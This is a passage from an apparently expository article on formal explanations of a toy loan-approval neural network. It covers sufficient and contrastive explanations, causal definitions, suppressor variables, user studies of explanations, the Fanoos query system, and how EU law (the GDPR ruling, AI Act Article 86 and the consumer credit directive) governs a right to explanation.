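| What was enough to produce it? | Which features guarantee it | Debt alone, or income and spending together |
| How did the model compute it? | Part of the answer, if the proof covers components inside the network | Two neurons measure the gap between income and spending |
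| Why did the model learn to do this? | Nothing | |
| Is the reason a good one? | Only whether the model obeys a rule that a person has written down | More spending can turn a refusal into an approval |

An output set cannot explain why the model learned its behaviour, because the analysis starts from the finished weights. If two different sets of loan records produced the same weights, both networks would have the same guarantees. That explanation would have to come from the training data and process.

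Someone has to supply the standard for judging whether the reason is a good one. Logit b is the absolute difference between income and spending, so spending far more than they earn helps applicants as much as earning far more than they spend. The network refuses an applicant at (0.5, 0.5, 0) but approves one at (0.5, 1, 0), who differs only in spending more. A verifier would find this pair if someone used it to check that extra spending never helps, but it would not check that property otherwise.

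### The alternative behind the question

Philosophers have long connected causes with alternatives. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) traces this idea to David Hume, for whom one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, which he called the foil. People often leave the foil unstated. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door might be asking why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why someone else didn't open it. In a 2019 review of social science research on explanation, Tim Miller concluded that questions usually imply a contrast, and that people expect a few selected causes instead of a complete list.

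Formal explanations also have foils, but the choice is narrow. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), a sufficient explanation answers why the classifier assigned this class, and a contrastive explanation answers why it did not assign a different one. The applicant may instead want to know why the bank didn't offer a smaller loan, but this network has no class for that, so no guarantee about the network can answer the question. If the applicant wants to know why the bank approved a neighbour, the useful comparison is with the neighbour's features, which play a role similar to the baseline for a Shapley value.

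### Enough to guarantee the answer, but not its cause

An applicant who is told that their debt alone guaranteed the refusal may decide to pay it off and apply again. But the network also refuses an applicant with no debt, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), by a margin of 0.4. Since the refusal would have happened without the debt, debt alone fails Hume's test, even though it was enough to produce the refusal.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more precise definition of a cause. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts caused an outcome if changing them, while holding other chosen facts as they actually were, would have changed the outcome, and if no smaller set meets this condition. When the only facts considered are the input features and the network's answer, and no feature affects another, these causes are exactly the contrastive explanations. In the example, they are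 {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, so debt (x3) is part of both causes but is not a cause on its own.

The two researchers' 2005 definition is more permissive because it also allows the test under altered circumstances. If the applicant's income had been 1, a debt of 0 would have brought approval and a debt of 1 would not have, so debt counts as a cause by itself. The choice between these definitions depends on what the explanation is for. The 2015 definition is more useful for deciding whether paying off the debt is worthwhile, since it keeps the applicant's actual income.

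*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls an explanation of minimal size an obvious choice when there are many. Here that means presenting {x3}, the explanation most likely to lead the applicant to do something that won't work.

Contrastive explanations can also mislead, because a verifier varies features independently, while real features often change together. Suppose that regular spending includes debt repayments, so clearing the debt also lowers spending from 0.5 to 0.05. The applicant is then at (0.5, 0.05, 0), where logit b is 0.45 and logit a is 0.4, and the network approves the loan. The verifier's result is still correct, since changing x3 alone can't alter the answer, but paying off this applicant's debt changes two features at once and would get the loan approved.

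### Features that matter to the model but not to the outcome

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most explanation methods lack a formal definition of a correct explanation. Their example is LIME, whose creators never defined which features it ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important. Proposed axioms, such as giving no importance to a feature the function ignores, are sanity checks that leave most of that definition open.

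Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but improve its prediction when combined with other features. In the simplest case, X1 = Y − X2, where Y is the outcome and X2 is unrelated to it. The best model adds the two features, because X1 + X2 = Y.

In a loan version, suppose an applicant's bank balance on payday, Y, alone determines whether they will repay. The bank sees only the balance on the day of the application, X1, and the amount spent since payday, X2. If people apply at random times of the month, X2 can be unrelated to Y. A model that ignored X2 would still make worse decisions, because it would penalise people for applying late in the month.

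Let the bank refuse anyone for whom X1 + X2 is below 0.5, and let each feature range from 0 to 1. For an applicant with a balance of 0.2 who has spent 0.1, a verifier would establish that

```
neither feature alone guarantees refusal
both features together do                         {X1, X2}
changing either feature alone can bring approval  {X1} and {X2}
```

All of this is true of the model, including that the bank would have approved the loan if X2 had been 0.3. But if the applicant had actually spent another 0.2, the balance would have fallen to zero and the sum would still have been 0.3. Haufe and colleagues point out that real interventions on X2 in this case don't change the model's output.

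Suppressors can also have a large influence when they remove only part of the noise. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 or −1, X1 is the outcome plus random noise, and X2 is a second source of noise that is correlated with the first. The best linear rule subtracts a multiple of X2:

```
X1 − (c·s1/s2)·X2
```

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the multiple is 1.01, so the unrelated feature has slightly more weight than the informative one. X1 alone predicts the outcome correctly 87% of the time, and the combined rule does so 97% of the time. A common test of an explanation removes the features it calls important and checks whether the predictions get worse. X2 would pass that test easily.

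Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. They list Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that lack it, although for Shapley values this can depend on the choice of v(S). Sufficient explanations aren't on their list, but the loan case shows that these also lack the property.

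The usual reply is that an explanation of a model describes the model, not the world. X2 does affect the model's output, and an explanation that hid this would be false. The complaint about missing definitions also doesn't apply to sufficient and contrastive explanations, because each has a definition independent of the program that computes it. A verifier can therefore show when a proposed explanation is wrong.

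This reply is enough for someone who only wants to know what the model does, such as a developer looking for features to delete, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to know whether the model relies on sensible evidence. Suppose a verifier proves that changing an applicant's recorded sex can change the model's answer. The model might be using sex as a sign of poor credit, or it might be using it to correct another feature for a difference between the sexes unrelated to repayment. The network can compute the same function in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose.

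But the proposed requirement is too strict as a general standard. Suppose borrowers default exactly when they have one of two characteristics but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither characteristic alone is associated with default, so a method that meets the requirement would have to give both zero importance, even though together they determine the outcome. One purpose Haufe and colleagues discuss is finding unknown interactions, for instance between genes.

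It is also unclear how often suppressors distort explanations of real models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. A plausible medical case is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to adjust for this.

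Facts about a model are the poorest guide to the world when they are used as advice. Changing a feature can reverse a loan refusal without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that, in general, recommending effective actions requires complete knowledge of the causal relations among the features. Neither observational data alone nor a proof about the network can supply that knowledge.

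### How people use explanations

Researchers often judge formal explanations by their size. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, treats interpretability as a matter of how succinctly the information a classifier uses justifies its prediction. Experiments are needed to show whether short explanations help people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that act on beliefs and goals, found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. It considers people's preference for them separately from whether they support appropriate trust, because people may prefer explanations that are less effective.

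In an earlier experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, described in the same paper, participants received explanations of what an autonomous vehicle had done. Those who received contrastive explanations did not understand the vehicle significantly better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. The right explanation may therefore depend on the task. A person contesting a refusal has to assign responsibility, which is closer to deciding who was accountable than to understanding the vehicle.

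Other experiments compare four conditions: a person with an AI's answer and an explanation, a person with the answer alone, a person without help, and the AI without a person. According to Haufe and colleagues, a growing number of studies find no correlation between providing explanations and how well people and AI perform together. Some also find that the trust people gain from explanations is unrelated to the AI's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues, whose study they cite, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

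None of these experiments tested formally guaranteed explanations. A guarantee would ensure that an explanation is true of the model, but people could still misunderstand it. They might also take "proved" to mean that the decision was right, which could make overreliance worse. Researchers could test for misunderstanding directly with the loan example by telling participants that debt was enough to guarantee refusal, then asking whether clearing the debt would bring approval. Participants who say yes have mistaken a sufficient condition for a cause.

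### Letting people ask their own questions

A fixed type of explanation can't suit every meaning of "why". Bayani and Mitsch, in *Fanoos*, describe a system that lets users choose the question and the level of detail. They demonstrated it on a network that balances a double pendulum and on a model of a computer's processor use. A user can ask three kinds of question:

- When do you do something?
- What do you do when some condition holds?
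- What are the circumstances in which some combination of inputs and outputs occurs?

The questions and answers use named conditions such as "move at high speed". Each condition has an exact definition, so a solver can reason about it. "High", for instance, might mean above the 90th percentile in a sample of data. Users can add their own conditions and ask for a more or less abstract answer.

To answer a question, Fanoos cuts the input space into boxes and passes each one through the network with interval arithmetic. It discards boxes whose inputs and possible outputs can't match the question. It cuts the remaining boxes further, up to a limit, and uses the named conditions to describe those that are left.

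In the loan example, a user could ask when the network approves a loan. Once Fanoos has cut the ranges of income and spending in half and the range of debt into quarters, it can discard every box with debt above 0.75, because logit a is at least 1.15 there and logit b is at most 1. It can't yet discard the boxes with debt between 0.5 and 0.75, so its answer would be that approval requires a debt of at most 0.75. The true limit is 0.6, and smaller boxes would bring the answer closer to it.

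Because the answer over-approximates the situations that fit the question, it gives a necessary condition for approval, not a sufficient one. An applicant with a debt of 0.7 could easily mistake "debt of at most 0.75" for a promise of approval. Bayani and Mitsch's system, Fanoos, also lets users add "usually" to a question. It then answers from random samples, which keeps very rare cases from cluttering the answer but gives up the guarantee.

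*ExplAIner* (2026) proposes a query language for classifiers, in which users can request sufficient or contrastive explanations. Such systems help people who know what they want to ask, but they don't choose the right question for an applicant who only asks "why?".

### What the law requires

European courts have begun to decide what such an applicant is owed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman in Austria whose mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain personal data equally, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

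The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

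This rules out some proven explanations. The space explanations for heart attack risk average 51 conditions, which would probably not count as concise. The Court did suggest that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is close to a contrastive explanation, but "to what extent" requires amounts as well as features. In the loan example, the bank could say that, with spending unchanged, no income would have brought approval unless debt fell below 0.1, and a verifier can prove this.

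The Court requires the company to explain what it "actually applied", so a merely plausible account is not enough. The Court doesn't require proof, but proof could be useful when a company claims that its model is a trade secret. The Court ruled that the company must then give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An authority with access to the network could check a proof of the explanation without revealing the weights to the applicant. It would still need other evidence that the company had used that network with that applicant's data.

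Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that credit scoring counts as high-risk.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The text on EUR-Lex doesn't list Article 86, the source of this right, among the postponed provisions, so as worded the right already applies. But applicants probably can't rely on it until the classification rules apply. Even then, the Act will cover systems introduced before 2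 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 adds limited value because the CJEU has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly. Loans are covered by a more specific law, the EU's consumer credit directive. As reproduced by Lawplayer, it entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their personal data. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

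Article 86 would matter most where a person makes the final decision using a model's score. The bank would then have to explain the score's role in the decision, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it and whether officers ever do. A verifier analyses only the network, so the bank has to supply this information itself.
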